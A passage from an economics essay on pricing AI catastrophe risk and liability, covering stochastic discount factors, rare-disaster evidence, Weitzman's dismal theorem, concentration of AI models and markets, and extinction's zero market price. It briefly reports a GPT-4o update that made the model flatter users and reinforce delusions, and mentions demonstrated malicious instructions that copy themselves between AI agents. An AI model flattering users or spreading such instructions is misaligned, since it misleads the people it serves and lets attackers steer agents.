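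The opposite mistake is to overlook the extra value of a project that pays off in bad times. Gollier's examples are earthquake-resistant construction, capacity to treat patients in a pandemic and a strategic petroleum reserve. Most governments discount every project at the same rate and so ignore the insurance these projects provide. France is the exception. It uses a risk-free rate of 1.2% and adds 2 percentage points for each unit of the project's beta, which measures how strongly its benefits respond to changes in total consumption. At those rates, an expected $100 million in ten years' time is worth about $73 million today if beta is 1, $89 million if beta is 0 and $108 million if beta is −1.

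Norway used a simpler scheme of this kind from 1997, but a 2012 report recommended a single rate, partly because interested parties could influence the estimates of each project's risk. That objection would be stronger for AI losses, because there is much less history from which to estimate their risk. But in Gollier's model, if everyone valued all their projects at a single rate, their average cost of capital, the harm would be equivalent to losing about 15% of global wealth. The model includes rare economic catastrophes so that it matches the risk premium and interest rates seen in markets.

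Companies make the same error when they apply their average cost of capital to all their investments, which Gollier describes as the private-sector version of the misread theorem. The error could bias an AI developer's decisions about safety. Suppose a safeguard costs $250 million and would remove the 1% chance of a $10 billion loss in the slump. The people who would otherwise share the loss should be willing to pay up to about $404 million for it, but a developer that compared its cost with the expected loss of $100 million would consider it a waste of money.

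## How economists price a loss that strikes in a disaster

Magill's charge for dependence is one case of a general method for pricing uncertain payments, which the economists Robert Lucas and Douglas Breeden developed in the late 1970s. In Lucas's model, the only assets are fruit trees. Nobody can store fruit or plant more trees, so people eat whatever grows, and a bad harvest leaves the population hungrier no matter who owns the trees. Trading shares in the trees therefore can't remove that risk and only sets the price at which people are willing to hold it.

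### The stochastic discount factor

The method, called consumption-based pricing, starts with someone who can pay a small amount V today for a claim that will pay an uncertain amount Y next year. Their consumption is C₀ today and C₁ next year, and d, a number slightly below 1, reflects their impatience.

1. Paying V today lowers their well-being by u′(C₀) × V.
2. The claim raises their well-being next year by u′(C₁) × Y. Seen from today, that is worth d × E[u′(C₁) × Y].
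3. If the gain is larger than the cost, people buy the claim and push up its price. If it is smaller, they sell. The price settles where the two are equal.

Rearranging gives

V = E[M × Y], where M = d × u′(C₁)/u′(C₀).

M is the stochastic discount factor, and it is high in futures where people will be poor. If relative risk aversion is the same at every level of consumption,

M = d × (C₁/C₀)^−γ.

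The first formula is more general than the second. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) points out that as long as nobody can make a riskless profit, some M prices every traded asset, even if many risks have no market. Calculating M from total consumption requires a stronger assumption, roughly that people are alike or have already shared their individual risks.

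Suppose consumption next year has a 99% chance of staying the same and a 1% chance of falling by 30%, with γ = 4 and d = 0.98. A claim to one dollar in the slump is worth 0.98 × 0.01 × 4.16, or about 4.1 cents, although it has only a 1% chance of paying. A claim to one dollar in normal times is worth about 97 cents. Someone who holds both is certain to receive a dollar, and the pair costs about 101.1 cents. A safe dollar next year is worth slightly more than a dollar today because it will still be there if the slump comes. Dividing 4.1 cents by 101.1 cents gives about 4.04 cents per dollar, which is why a 1% chance of losing $10 billion in the slump cost about $404 million. (Extinction is a different case. With nobody left to spend the money, the weight is zero.)

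### The last dollar and the whole loss

The weight of 4.16 applies only to a small extra loss in the slump. As in the $3 trillion example, the cost of the slump itself depends on the average weight over all the dollars lost. For a fractional fall of b, that average is ((1 − b)^(1−γ) − 1) / ((γ − 1) × b).

| Fall in consumption | Weight on a small extra loss, γ = 2 | Weight on a small extra loss, γ = 4 | Average weight over the fall, γ = 2 | Average weight over the fall, γ = 4 |
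|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.52 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| 30% | 2.04 | 4.16 | 1.43 | 2.13 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 16.00 | 2.00 | 4.67 |

With a relative risk aversion (γ) of 4, people would give up 0.63% of their consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing 30% of it, about twice the expected loss of 0.3%. To avoid a 1% chance of losing half, they would give up about 2.2%, more than four times the expected loss of 0.5%.

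Confusing the two weights can produce large errors. A regulator estimating the value of preventing the slump needs the average weight. Someone deciding who should pay one more $10 billion bill during the slump needs the weight on a small extra loss, which is about twice the average for a 30% fall and more than three times the average for a 50% fall.

### What past disasters imply

For years these weights did not match the prices investors paid. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro 2006) reports that shares in the G7 economies returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government bills. If consumption only ever fluctuates mildly, the formula for M gives a gap of γ times the variance of consumption growth. With γ = 4 and growth that typically strays 2 percentage points from its average, that gap is 0.16 percentage points. Matching the observed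 7 points would take a γ of about 175. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott drew attention to this "equity premium puzzle" in 1985.

Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors were worried about rare crashes on the scale of the Great Depression. Barro agreed, and thought other economists had resisted the idea because they believed it required disasters larger and more frequent than any on record. He examined GDP per person in 35 countries over the twentieth century and found 60 falls of 15% or more, excluding the demobilisations after the world wars. That is a 1.7% chance per country per year. The average fall was 29%, close to the 31% fall in the American Depression, and the worst was 64%, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War.

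If government bills never defaulted, disasters that happen with probability p would add

p × E[b × ((1 − b)^−γ − 1)]

to the return that investors demand on shares. Here b is the fraction lost, and the bracket is the amount by which the weight in the disaster exceeds 1. Bills did often fail in wartime, mostly through inflation, so Barro assumed that they lose as much as shares in 40% of disasters, which lowers the premium. With γ = 4 he got 3.6 percentage points, or 5.4 after allowing for the debt that companies typically carry. With γ = 3 the figures drop to 1.6 and 2.4. Matching the full 7 points takes a γ of about 4.3.

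These results depend heavily on a few very large disasters. If one applies the formula to Barro's list with γ = 4, the ten falls of 45% or more, all in the Second World War, account for about 85% of the disaster premium, and Germany and Greece alone account for more than a third. The weight on a small extra loss averages about 7.7 across all 60 disasters, but it is only 3.9 at the average fall of 29%. A 1% chance of a $10 billion loss that always arrived with a disaster drawn from this list would therefore cost about $720 million, much more than the $404 million for a slump of exactly 30%. Pricing economy-wide AI losses from a single "typical" disaster will probably underestimate their cost.

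*Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, however, estimates from more than a century of data from 24 countries that countries later regained roughly half of the consumption they had lost. Allowing for these recoveries makes the premium for disaster risk substantially smaller. Recoveries also matter for liability, because courts are slow. If consumption falls by 30% and regains half of that loss before the developer has to pay, the weight on the bill with γ = 4 is about 1.9 instead of 4.2.

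The value of γ is also less certain than the calculations suggest. Barro took 3 and 4 from the range of about 2 to 5 that finance researchers usually consider, and showed that 4 roughly fits share returns. If investors demand part of their premium for reasons other than disaster risk, the same data would imply a lower γ and therefore a lower price for disaster losses.

### How thick the tail is

Since the worst cases matter so much, the cost of a disaster depends on how quickly probability falls as losses get larger. In *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, Barro and Jin (2011) used national accounts from 36 countries to examine every fall of 10% or more in consumption or GDP per person, and found that a power law fits the sizes well. Let s be normal consumption divided by consumption in the disaster, so s is 2 if consumption halves and 4 if it falls by three quarters. Under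 a power law with exponent α, doubling s divides the probability of a disaster at least that bad by 2^α.

Doubling s also multiplies the marginal-utility weight by 2^γ. If α and γ are both 4, a disaster that is twice as bad is 16 times less likely and has 16 times the weight. Each doubling then adds the same amount to the expected cost of a small extra loss, and because s has no upper limit, the total is infinite. The cost is finite only if α is greater than γ.

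The next table gives the average weight on a small extra loss, assuming that every disaster cuts consumption by at least 10% and that a single power law describes the sizes of all disasters.

| Tail exponent α | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.5 | no limit |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 |

Barro and Jin put the exponent for the upper tail at around 4. Brzeziński (2013), in *Relative risk aversion and power-law distribution of macroeconomic disasters*, replicated their results with a more refined method and a more comprehensive data set. The estimate is still imprecise. An earlier draft of Barro and Jin's paper, which defines the exponent so that it is one higher for the same tail, gave a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 7, equivalent to about 2.5 to 6 in the table. At γ = 3, exponents in that range give weights from a moderate 2.7 to unlimited.

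The total is unlimited only because it includes disasters far worse than the largest fall in Barro's list of 60, which was 64%. In those disasters, people would have almost nothing to eat. The result therefore doesn't mean that an extra dollar lost in a disaster really has unlimited cost. But an AI catastrophe worse than any war or depression would also be outside the historical record, so we cannot tell from historical data which row of the table applies to it.

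### What society would pay to limit a catastrophe

Many possible catastrophes have never happened, so their likelihood can't be estimated from past cases. *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes* (Pindyck and Wang, 2009) tries to infer the risks from financial markets, with events such as nuclear terrorism and engineered pandemics in mind. In its model, sudden shocks destroy a random fraction of the capital stock, which includes people's skills and companies' know-how as well as buildings and machines. Share prices fall by the same fraction.

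They estimated the rate and size of the shocks from American data for 1947 to 2008, using the variance and skewness of monthly share returns and the frequency of extreme months. They then estimated γ at about 3.1 from the extra return on shares. Shocks arrive about every 1.4 years on average, and most do little damage, with a mean loss of 4%. A loss of 15% or more has a 1.7% chance in any year and about a 57% chance of happening at least once in 50 years.

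Pindyck and Wang then asked what permanent tax on consumption people would accept if the revenue could limit the damage from every future shock. To limit losses to 15%, people would pay almost 7% of consumption. They would pay 2.4% for a limit of 20%, and only 0.8% for a limit of 25%, because larger shocks are so rare in the model. These figures measure what protection is worth, not whether anyone could provide it at that price.

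In the model, insurance against shocks of every size costs 1.3 times the expected payout. Insurance that pays only for losses of 15% or more costs 1.9 times the expected payout, and insurance that pays only for losses of 40% or more costs 5.6 times. The multiple rises because the premium for each possible shock is its probability times its marginal-utility weight, which is greater for larger losses. The people in the model are identical and suffer the same shock together, so the price settles where no one wants to buy or sell insurance. Insurance against losses of 15% or more would cost about 7.3% of consumption, slightly more than the tax people would accept to prevent such losses. But insurance only moves money from one person to another after a disaster, while the tax would stop the worst of the damage.

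Pindyck and Wang's estimated distribution seems less similar to the one Barro and Jin found in historical data than they suggest. Shocks above 10% average about 14% in their model, while the historical estimates they cite for falls of that size average 20% to 22%. The difference grows in the tail, where their exponent is about 23. Their model implies a loss of 30% or more about once in 5,300 years, whereas countries in Barro's data suffered one about every 146 years. Their model tracks capital and Barro's data track GDP, but that cannot explain much of the gap. A more likely reason is that Pindyck and Wang extrapolated from small shocks in a period without catastrophes. If the twentieth century is a fair guide, their estimates for very large losses are too low. But their model also treats every loss as permanent, and allowing for recoveries would reduce what people would pay to avoid one.

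### The dismal theorem

All of these calculations assume that people know the probabilities. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that if people have to learn them from limited experience, the expected value of M can become infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem. Since E[M] is the price today of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, an infinite value would mean that people should give up nearly everything they have now to secure a little more later.

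Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and people know both. Then

E[M] = d × exp(−γm + ½γ²s²),

which is finite. Very deep falls have enormous weights, but under a bell curve they become rare even faster than the weights grow.

If people don't know s and must estimate it from a finite number of past observations, they have to average over many bell curves, some of them very wide. In Weitzman's main example, the result is a Student-t distribution, which is close to a bell curve in the middle but has thicker tails. With γ = 4, every tenfold fall in consumption multiplies the weight by 10,000. If the tail follows a power of 20 in the logarithm of consumption, a hundred-billionfold fall is only about seven times less likely than a ten-billionfold one. The product of weight and probability therefore grows more than a thousandfold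 between the two, and it keeps growing for larger falls. More data make the tail thinner, so this growth starts at larger falls, but no finite amount of data prevents it.

Weitzman's tail is thicker than Barro and Jin's. Barro and Jin apply a power law to the ratio of normal to disaster consumption, and the cost stays finite as long as γ is below α. Weitzman applies one to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the cost infinite for any constant γ above zero.

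Weitzman did not think that society should spend everything on precaution, so he kept the amount worth spending finite by setting a floor under consumption. He derived the floor from something like the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death. Nobody knows this value for a whole civilisation, and with γ = 2, a tenfold difference between guesses changes the result a hundredfold. If the value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption and the weight there is about 10,000. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1% and the weight is about a million. Ignoring the discount for delay, a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the floor then adds about 1 to the expected value of M in the first case and about 100 in the second.

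The climate economist William Nordhaus agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which leave out many uncertain situations. For the theorem to hold, the probability distribution must have a thick enough tail, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected cost is finite if consumption cannot fall below some known level, or if an extra dollar stops gaining value once people are close to starvation.

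Another reply came later from Nordhaus, who argued that how much to spend on such events depends partly on how well society can use new knowledge to prevent them, according to the Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*. Weitzman's model has only two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away, and he acknowledged that this plays down the chance to learn and adapt in between. How much this reply helps with AI depends on how fast the harm happens. People could respond to a slow loss of control over important systems, but they would have little time to learn from a failure that spread within days.

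Weitzman (2011) replied that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" behind his approach than to its formal version. His original article had argued that replacing infinity with a large finite number does not solve the problem, because the number still depends on a floor or cut-off that nobody can justify. He seems right about this, even if Nordhaus is right that the exact theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The table of tail exponents shows that the average weight is similarly sensitive even when it is finite. With γ = 3, lowering the exponent from 6 to 4 doubles the average weight, and the data do not rule out either value.

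Weitzman also found that the thickness of the tail matters much less when a risk affects only a small part of a society's assets, because the loss can't exceed the value of that part. Most harms to individual customers of an AI company are limited in this way. But when an economy-wide loss has no clear upper limit, a court or insurer has no reliable figure for the full expected cost to charge a developer in advance.

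### Several catastrophes at once

Even a reliable figure for one catastrophe would not be enough to decide whether to prevent it. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that large catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time, because each changes how much people will have left to spend on preventing the others.

In their simplest example, consumption is 1 today, and two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that later date. With γ = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 33% of consumption, now and later, to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only one. If the other is coming as well, they would give up 40%, because they expect to be poorer and value what remains more highly. This effect requires γ to be greater than 1. To prevent both, they would give up 60%, which is less than twice the 40%, because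 people who have already given up 40% have less to spare.

Suppose that preventing each one costs 35% of consumption. Each is worth preventing on its own, because the benefit is 40%. But once society has paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what is left, so society should prevent only one. In another of their examples, the benefit of preventing the first of three catastrophes is far above the cost, while the benefits of preventing the other two are only modestly above theirs. If society could prevent just one, it should choose the first, but when it can prevent more than one, the best policy is to prevent only the second and third.

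These examples involve sacrifices of a third of all consumption or more, and the effect is tiny for smaller sacrifices. With γ = 4, preventing a 1% chance of losing 30% of consumption is worth 0.630% of consumption, and preventing two such independent risks is worth 1.257%, almost exactly twice as much. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore works for most individual AI safeguards, but it starts to fail when safeguards take up a noticeable share of the economy or when there are many of them.

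Some catastrophes are also related directly. For example, Martin and Pindyck note that measures against nuclear terrorism might help prevent bioterrorism too. Similarly, a safeguard that stopped an AI model from helping people make biological weapons would reduce both the risk of a pandemic and the developer's liability, so an analyst who counted only the AI losses would undervalue the safeguard.

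## Which AI losses would move with total wealth, and in which direction

A widely shared loss costs much more than its expected value only if people are poorer when it arrives. The slump examples assumed they would be. But a large AI failure could cause damage without making the country noticeably poorer, or it could happen after AI had already made people much richer, when they could more easily afford the same loss.

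AI losses can be correlated with one another, as when one faulty model harms thousands of businesses on the same day, or with total wealth. Correlation between claims is a problem for an insurer that pools them, but only correlation with total wealth sets a minimum cost for spreading a loss, however widely it is spread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists a change in legal doctrine among the events that could raise claims against many AI companies at once. Such a ruling mostly moves money from companies to victims, so claims could rise sharply while total wealth barely changed.

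### Many companies, few models

According to Trout and colleagues, three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If one of them introduces a flaw, every application built on that model can inherit it. Businesses using those applications then make similar mistakes, and their customers lose money at about the same time. Such a flaw can arise without an attack. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions.

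Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, regard this concentration as the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. Trout and colleagues give some reasons the damage might stay limited. Each developer runs several families of models that fail in different ways, most application builders keep a rival's model ready as a backup, and developers patch flaws quickly. A backup helps less when a model gives subtly wrong answers than when it goes down, because nobody knows it is time to switch. Some attacks, such as malicious instructions that copy themselves from one AI agent to another, could in principle hit every developer's models, but so far they have appeared only in researchers' demonstrations.

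The best precedent for a failure of this kind is a non-AI one, the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its software on Windows computers in July 2024. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

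That is about 0.02% of a year's American output. The estimate leaves out smaller companies and most foreign ones, but even a total five times as large would be only about 0.1%. With γ = 4, a 0.1% fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth 0.4% more. Like Toyota's sudden-acceleration cases, the outage hit many customers at once, but the loss was small relative to national wealth. Its victims' losses were highly correlated with one another but almost uncorrelated with total wealth, so millions of shareholders could have borne them for little more than their expected value. The same would be true of an AI failure ten times as costly.

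### Payments, clouds and cryptography

An AI failure can make a whole country poorer only if it harms people who never dealt with the developer. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes how a cyberattack could do this by disabling a payment system, a cloud provider or a widely used software platform. Banks and businesses that depend on it would be unable to make payments, trade or give customers access to their deposits, and the disruption would spread to others waiting for their money.

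AI could make such attacks easier, though it also helps defenders. In more than 70% of cases reported in 2026 up to October, software providers had almost no time to fix a vulnerability before attackers used it. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, the share was less than half that in 2021, when a typical provider had nearly 300 days to fix a vulnerability.

Companies share cryptography even more widely than models or clouds. Two banks with different software suppliers may still rely on the same algorithms to keep messages secret and to check who sent them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, during tests of unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. These flaws are mathematical, so a bank could not escape them by changing suppliers. They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from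 NIST, the US standards agency, and the two companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both are bringing forward their own move to the new standards to the first half of 2027.

The disclosure is an example of a shared weakness, not of a loss. If defenders change algorithms before attackers can exploit the old ones, the disclosure will have lowered the risk. It would also be hard to base a liability case on it, because the flaws existed long before any AI developer did. But if attackers did exploit a weakness like this, few companies in an ordinary investor's portfolio could be sure of avoiding losses.

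An outage would have to be both widespread and long to count as economy-wide. The United States produces about $82 billion of goods and services a day. If an attack stopped a quarter of that for ten days and nobody caught up afterwards, the loss would be about $205 billion, or 0.7% of a year's output. Losing 10% would take about a three-month stoppage of 40% of the economy. Most outages would fall well short of this, partly because people make up some of the lost work and spending later, but a failure of payments or electricity that lasted for months might come close.

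Regulators are at least preparing for shorter disruptions. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities respond to several cyber incidents at once.

### Borrowed money

Losses from an AI accident could also spread through the AI industry's finances. Suppose a chipmaker buys a stake in a developer, the developer promises to buy the chipmaker's products, and both borrow against the revenue they expect. If an accident then drives away the developer's customers, the developer cuts its orders. The chipmaker loses sales while its stake loses value, and lenders to both companies have less revenue backing their loans.

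Vamvakidis and Wu cite a review of 14 such circular deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area has become more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. These companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

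The Bank expects that in a severe shock, investors who lose money on shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds, which would spread the losses beyond technology companies. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also describes how losses could spread to euro-area banks. Their direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets is not large, but they have strong links with investment funds and other non-banks that could pass losses on to them.

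In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value without any AI catastrophe. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank found only limited effects on other markets. Had the loss been permanent and borne entirely by American households, their yearly spending would have fallen by $120 billion, or 0.4% of American output, under a common rule of thumb that people spend 3 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. A stock market crash alone would therefore probably not cause an economy-wide loss, but it becomes much more dangerous if borrowers default and banks stop lending, as in 2008.

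### What a shareholder already owns

Shareholders, who are supposed to bear the developer's losses, are more exposed than the average citizen. investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration* (2026) reports that AI-related companies make up a growing share of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Chase's *Economic outlook* says the ten largest companies made up about 38% of the index in July 2026, roughly 10 percentage points more than the leaders of the dot-com era. The largest companies' share prices also depend heavily on future growth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, reported in May that the top ten made up 41% of the index's value but earned only 34% of its profits.

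The market has been this concentrated before. The top ten companies' share reached 39% in 1964, according to *Four charts that expose market concentration risk* by the investment firm Capital Group. But those companies included a telephone network, a carmaker and oil producers, which had little reason to fail together, whereas many of today's largest companies depend on AI.

An investor has $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund. If a developer that makes up 3% of the index fails and nothing else changes, the investor loses $3,000. If AI-related companies make up 45% of the index and the failure also halves the share prices of the other AI-related companies, the investor loses $24,000. With γ = 4, someone who cut their spending in the same proportion would value an extra dollar about three times as much as before. Most investors also have wages or pensions, so the true multiple is probably well below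 that, but they would still be poorer when the developer's bill had to be paid.

Buying foreign shares helps only partly. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* reports that the ten largest American companies make up about 25% of a leading world index.

A newly listed developer might at first have the opposite problem of too few small shareholders. Index weights depend on the shares that the public can trade, which can exclude shares held by founders and early investors. Aristotle Capital, another investment firm, studied three very large listings in 2026 with a combined value approaching $4 trillion. It estimated that together they would start at about 0.5% to 1.8% of the S&P 500 if they joined it, and would reach 4.5% to 7% over one to two years. Until then, most of the loss from a failure at such a company would fall on a much smaller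 group of owners.

The fall in a developer's own value also makes damages harder to pay. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion owes $200 billion in damages. If it can sell new shares at that valuation, it can raise the money by giving up a quarter of the company. If the accident has already halved its value because customers are leaving, it has to give up half. If its value has fallen below $200 billion, it can't raise enough by selling shares. If investors expect the whole sector to shrink, share prices would fall and put more developers in that position, including some that had nothing to do with the accident.

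There is a little statistical evidence that AI investment makes a company's shares rise and fall more strongly with the market as a whole. The economist Tania Babina and co-authors measured AI investment by employees' AI skills and found that companies that invested more tended to develop higher market betas, a measure of this sensitivity. The study covers companies that adopt AI in ordinary years, so it is weak evidence of how developers' shares would move in a catastrophe.

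### How large a trillion-dollar event is

Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which an AI disaster with roughly $100 billion of direct damage costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Most of the loss would come from the reaction, as insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI, regulators clamped down and investors pulled their money out. They compare this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Loss of life accounted for $14 billion of that and property damage for $42 billion, and much of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour.

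The trillion-dollar figure is based on scenarios for large cyberattacks, not on a forecast, and several of the report's contributors work for insurers or for a company that insures AI. But other scenarios produce losses of a similar size. In 2023 Lloyd's of London estimated that a major cyberattack on payment systems could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

The next table compares these events with annual American output of $30 trillion, using $3 trillion as an example of "several trillion". It assumes that consumption falls by the same percentage as output.

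| Event | Fall in yearly output | Weight on a small extra bill, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage ($5.4 billion) | 0.02% | 1.001 |
| 11 September attacks ($150 billion) | 0.5% | 1.02 |
| AI disaster ($3 trillion over five years) | 2% | 1.08 |
| AI disaster ($3 trillion in one year) | 10% | 1.52 |

Even a trillion-dollar event is at the lower edge of the economy-wide losses, and it raises the cost of bearing risk only modestly. A 1% chance of a developer owing $10 billion during the five-year version would cost society about $108 million, compared with an expected loss of $100 million. Including the $100 billion of direct damage would raise the total cost but wouldn't change this ratio much, as long as enough people shared the damage. The fourfold cost in the earlier slump example requires a 30% fall, comparable to the Great Depression.

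Some AI harms could plausibly be that large. Trout and colleagues put the direct, health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone, and many experts fear that AI could help terrorists cause a pandemic. Such estimates usually include a value for lives and health, so a $10 trillion loss does not mean that consumption fell by a third, and the weights in the table don't apply to it directly. A much deadlier engineered pandemic would clearly be an economy-wide loss, and so would a long collapse of critical infrastructure. A loss of control over AI could, at worst, cause extinction, the largest of the four sizes.

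### Harm in a richer world

Every route from AI failure to total wealth discussed so far makes people poorer. But the most dangerous systems would probably also be the most productive, so the harm they cause may come after a period of very fast growth. A financial crash is more likely if returns on AI disappoint investors, and a faulty update could come at any time. The correlation between losses and total wealth therefore probably differs in sign from one AI risk to another.

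The cost of a risk depends heavily on whose consumption is used to weight it. If AI has raised everyone's consumption by 50% when a loss arrives, the marginal-utility weight at γ = 4 is 1.5^−4, or about 0.2. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion would then cost only about $20 million. But if total consumption has risen by 50% while the typical household has become 25% poorer, because the gains went to other people, the weight for that household is 0.75^−4, or about 3.2. The same risk would cost it and others like it about $309 million.

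Chen (2026) models a world like this in *Hedging the Singularity*, although the paper is about share prices, not liability.

1. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can do, which raises total consumption by 50%.
2. The typical household's share of total consumption halves. Its own consumption is then 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it was.
3. The rest goes to AI owners, who hold founders' stakes and other private shares that the household can't buy.
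4. The household can buy shares in listed AI companies. These pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% afterwards. Since the total has also grown by half, their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while those of other companies rise to only 1.2 times.

Listed AI shares therefore pay most when the household is poorest, so the household will pay extra for them as insurance. The next table gives the resulting price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend. The last two columns show prices if one singularity in five causes extinction, which lowers them because dividends are worthless after extinction.

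| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares, with extinction risk | Other shares, with extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In the model, a 1% annual chance of a singularity is enough to double the price of AI shares relative to others. The effect is large because one dollar of AI dividends today becomes $3.20 after a singularity, and each of those dollars has a weight of about 3.2.

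Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, warns in a preface that AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from an outline. The paper is wrong to state that a household that dislikes risk enough would block AI development even when society as a whole stands to gain. Chen writes that the outline should have excluded extinction risk from this part of the model, and that the proposition then holds. The share prices do not depend on that proposition, and solving the model's pricing equation with the stated parameters reproduces the table's figures.

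The assumption that the household's share halves matters more than the error. Chen chose it to illustrate severe displacement and did not estimate it from data. With total consumption up by 50%, a household is worse off only if its share falls by more than a third. If its share falls by a quarter, the household ends up 12.5% richer, the weight drops to about 0.6, and AI stocks lose their value as insurance.

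The model implies that the AI owners would be the best bearers of liability risk in such a world. In one of Chen's examples, the household has 70% of total consumption before the singularity and the owners have 30%. Afterward the owners have 65% of a total that is 50% larger, so their consumption has more than tripled. An extra dollar is worth less than a hundredth as much to them as before, and they could carry the 1% risk of a $10 billion loss for under $1 million. Concentrated ownership, which slightly weakened the case for shareholders when the economy was stable, would strengthen it here. This works only if the owners are still rich after the accident. If most of their wealth was in the developer that failed, they are in the same position as the employee with all their savings in company stock.

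The cost of bearing a risk also depends on when people price it. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will have raised everyone's consumption by half by 2040. If it has, there is a 2% chance of an AI disaster that year which cuts consumption by 30% and brings a $10 billion bill. After the disaster, people would have 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times today's consumption, so they would still be slightly richer than they are now. Seen from today, the expected loss is $100 million and the cost of bearing it, in 2040 dollars, is about $136 million. Once the boom has happened, people compare the disaster with the other ways that year could go, in which they keep the higher income. The expected loss is then $200 million, and the cost of bearing it is about $783 million, almost four times the expected loss. A lawmaker writing a liability rule today for the distant future could therefore count the boom as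 partial protection, while an insurer selling a one-year policy in 2040 could not.

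## Why extinction has no market price, and what asset prices say about AI risk

In the disasters considered so far, an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they become. At extinction, it would be worth nothing because nobody would be left to spend it. An insurer's promise to pay every customer a billion dollars if humanity died out would therefore be worthless.

Liability fails for the same reason. The prospect of a judgment for human extinction costs a developer nothing unless the law collects damages before the catastrophe.

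### Doom and bliss

Andrews and Farboodi build this into the stochastic discount factor, M, by adding a random date T after which people's assets no longer affect how well off they are. M follows the usual formula before T and is zero afterward.

Finance theory normally rules out a price of zero for a claim that might pay off, because investors could then get a chance of a payoff for free. But a claim that pays only after human extinction is worth nothing to investors, because no one would be alive to collect.

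Extreme abundance also makes M zero. If AI gave everyone all they could want, an extra dollar would add nothing to anyone's well-being. An earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), calls the two extremes "doom" and "bliss" and shows that they affect asset prices identically.

Those effects apply to ordinary assets such as government bonds. Suppose d = 0.98 and γ = 4, and consumption will stay the same next year except for a 1% chance of one unusual event. The next table shows how each possible event changes today's price of a safe dollar paid next year, and its yield, the return from buying it today.

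| Event with a 1% chance | Weight on a dollar | Price of a safe dollar | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.0 cents | 2.0% |
| Consumption falls by 30% | 4.16 | 101.1 cents | −1.1% |
| Consumption falls by half | 16 | 112.7 cents | −11.3% |
| Extinction | 0 | 97.0 cents | 3.1% |
| Unlimited abundance | 0 | 97.0 cents | 3.1% |

The risk of a disaster that people would survive makes them want to save more, which lowers the yield, while the risk of extinction makes saving less worthwhile, which raises it. These effects can cancel out. A 1% chance of the 30% slump together with a 3.2% chance of extinction would leave the yield at 2.0%, so a normal yield doesn't prove that investors see no risk of either.

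### What people would pay to survive

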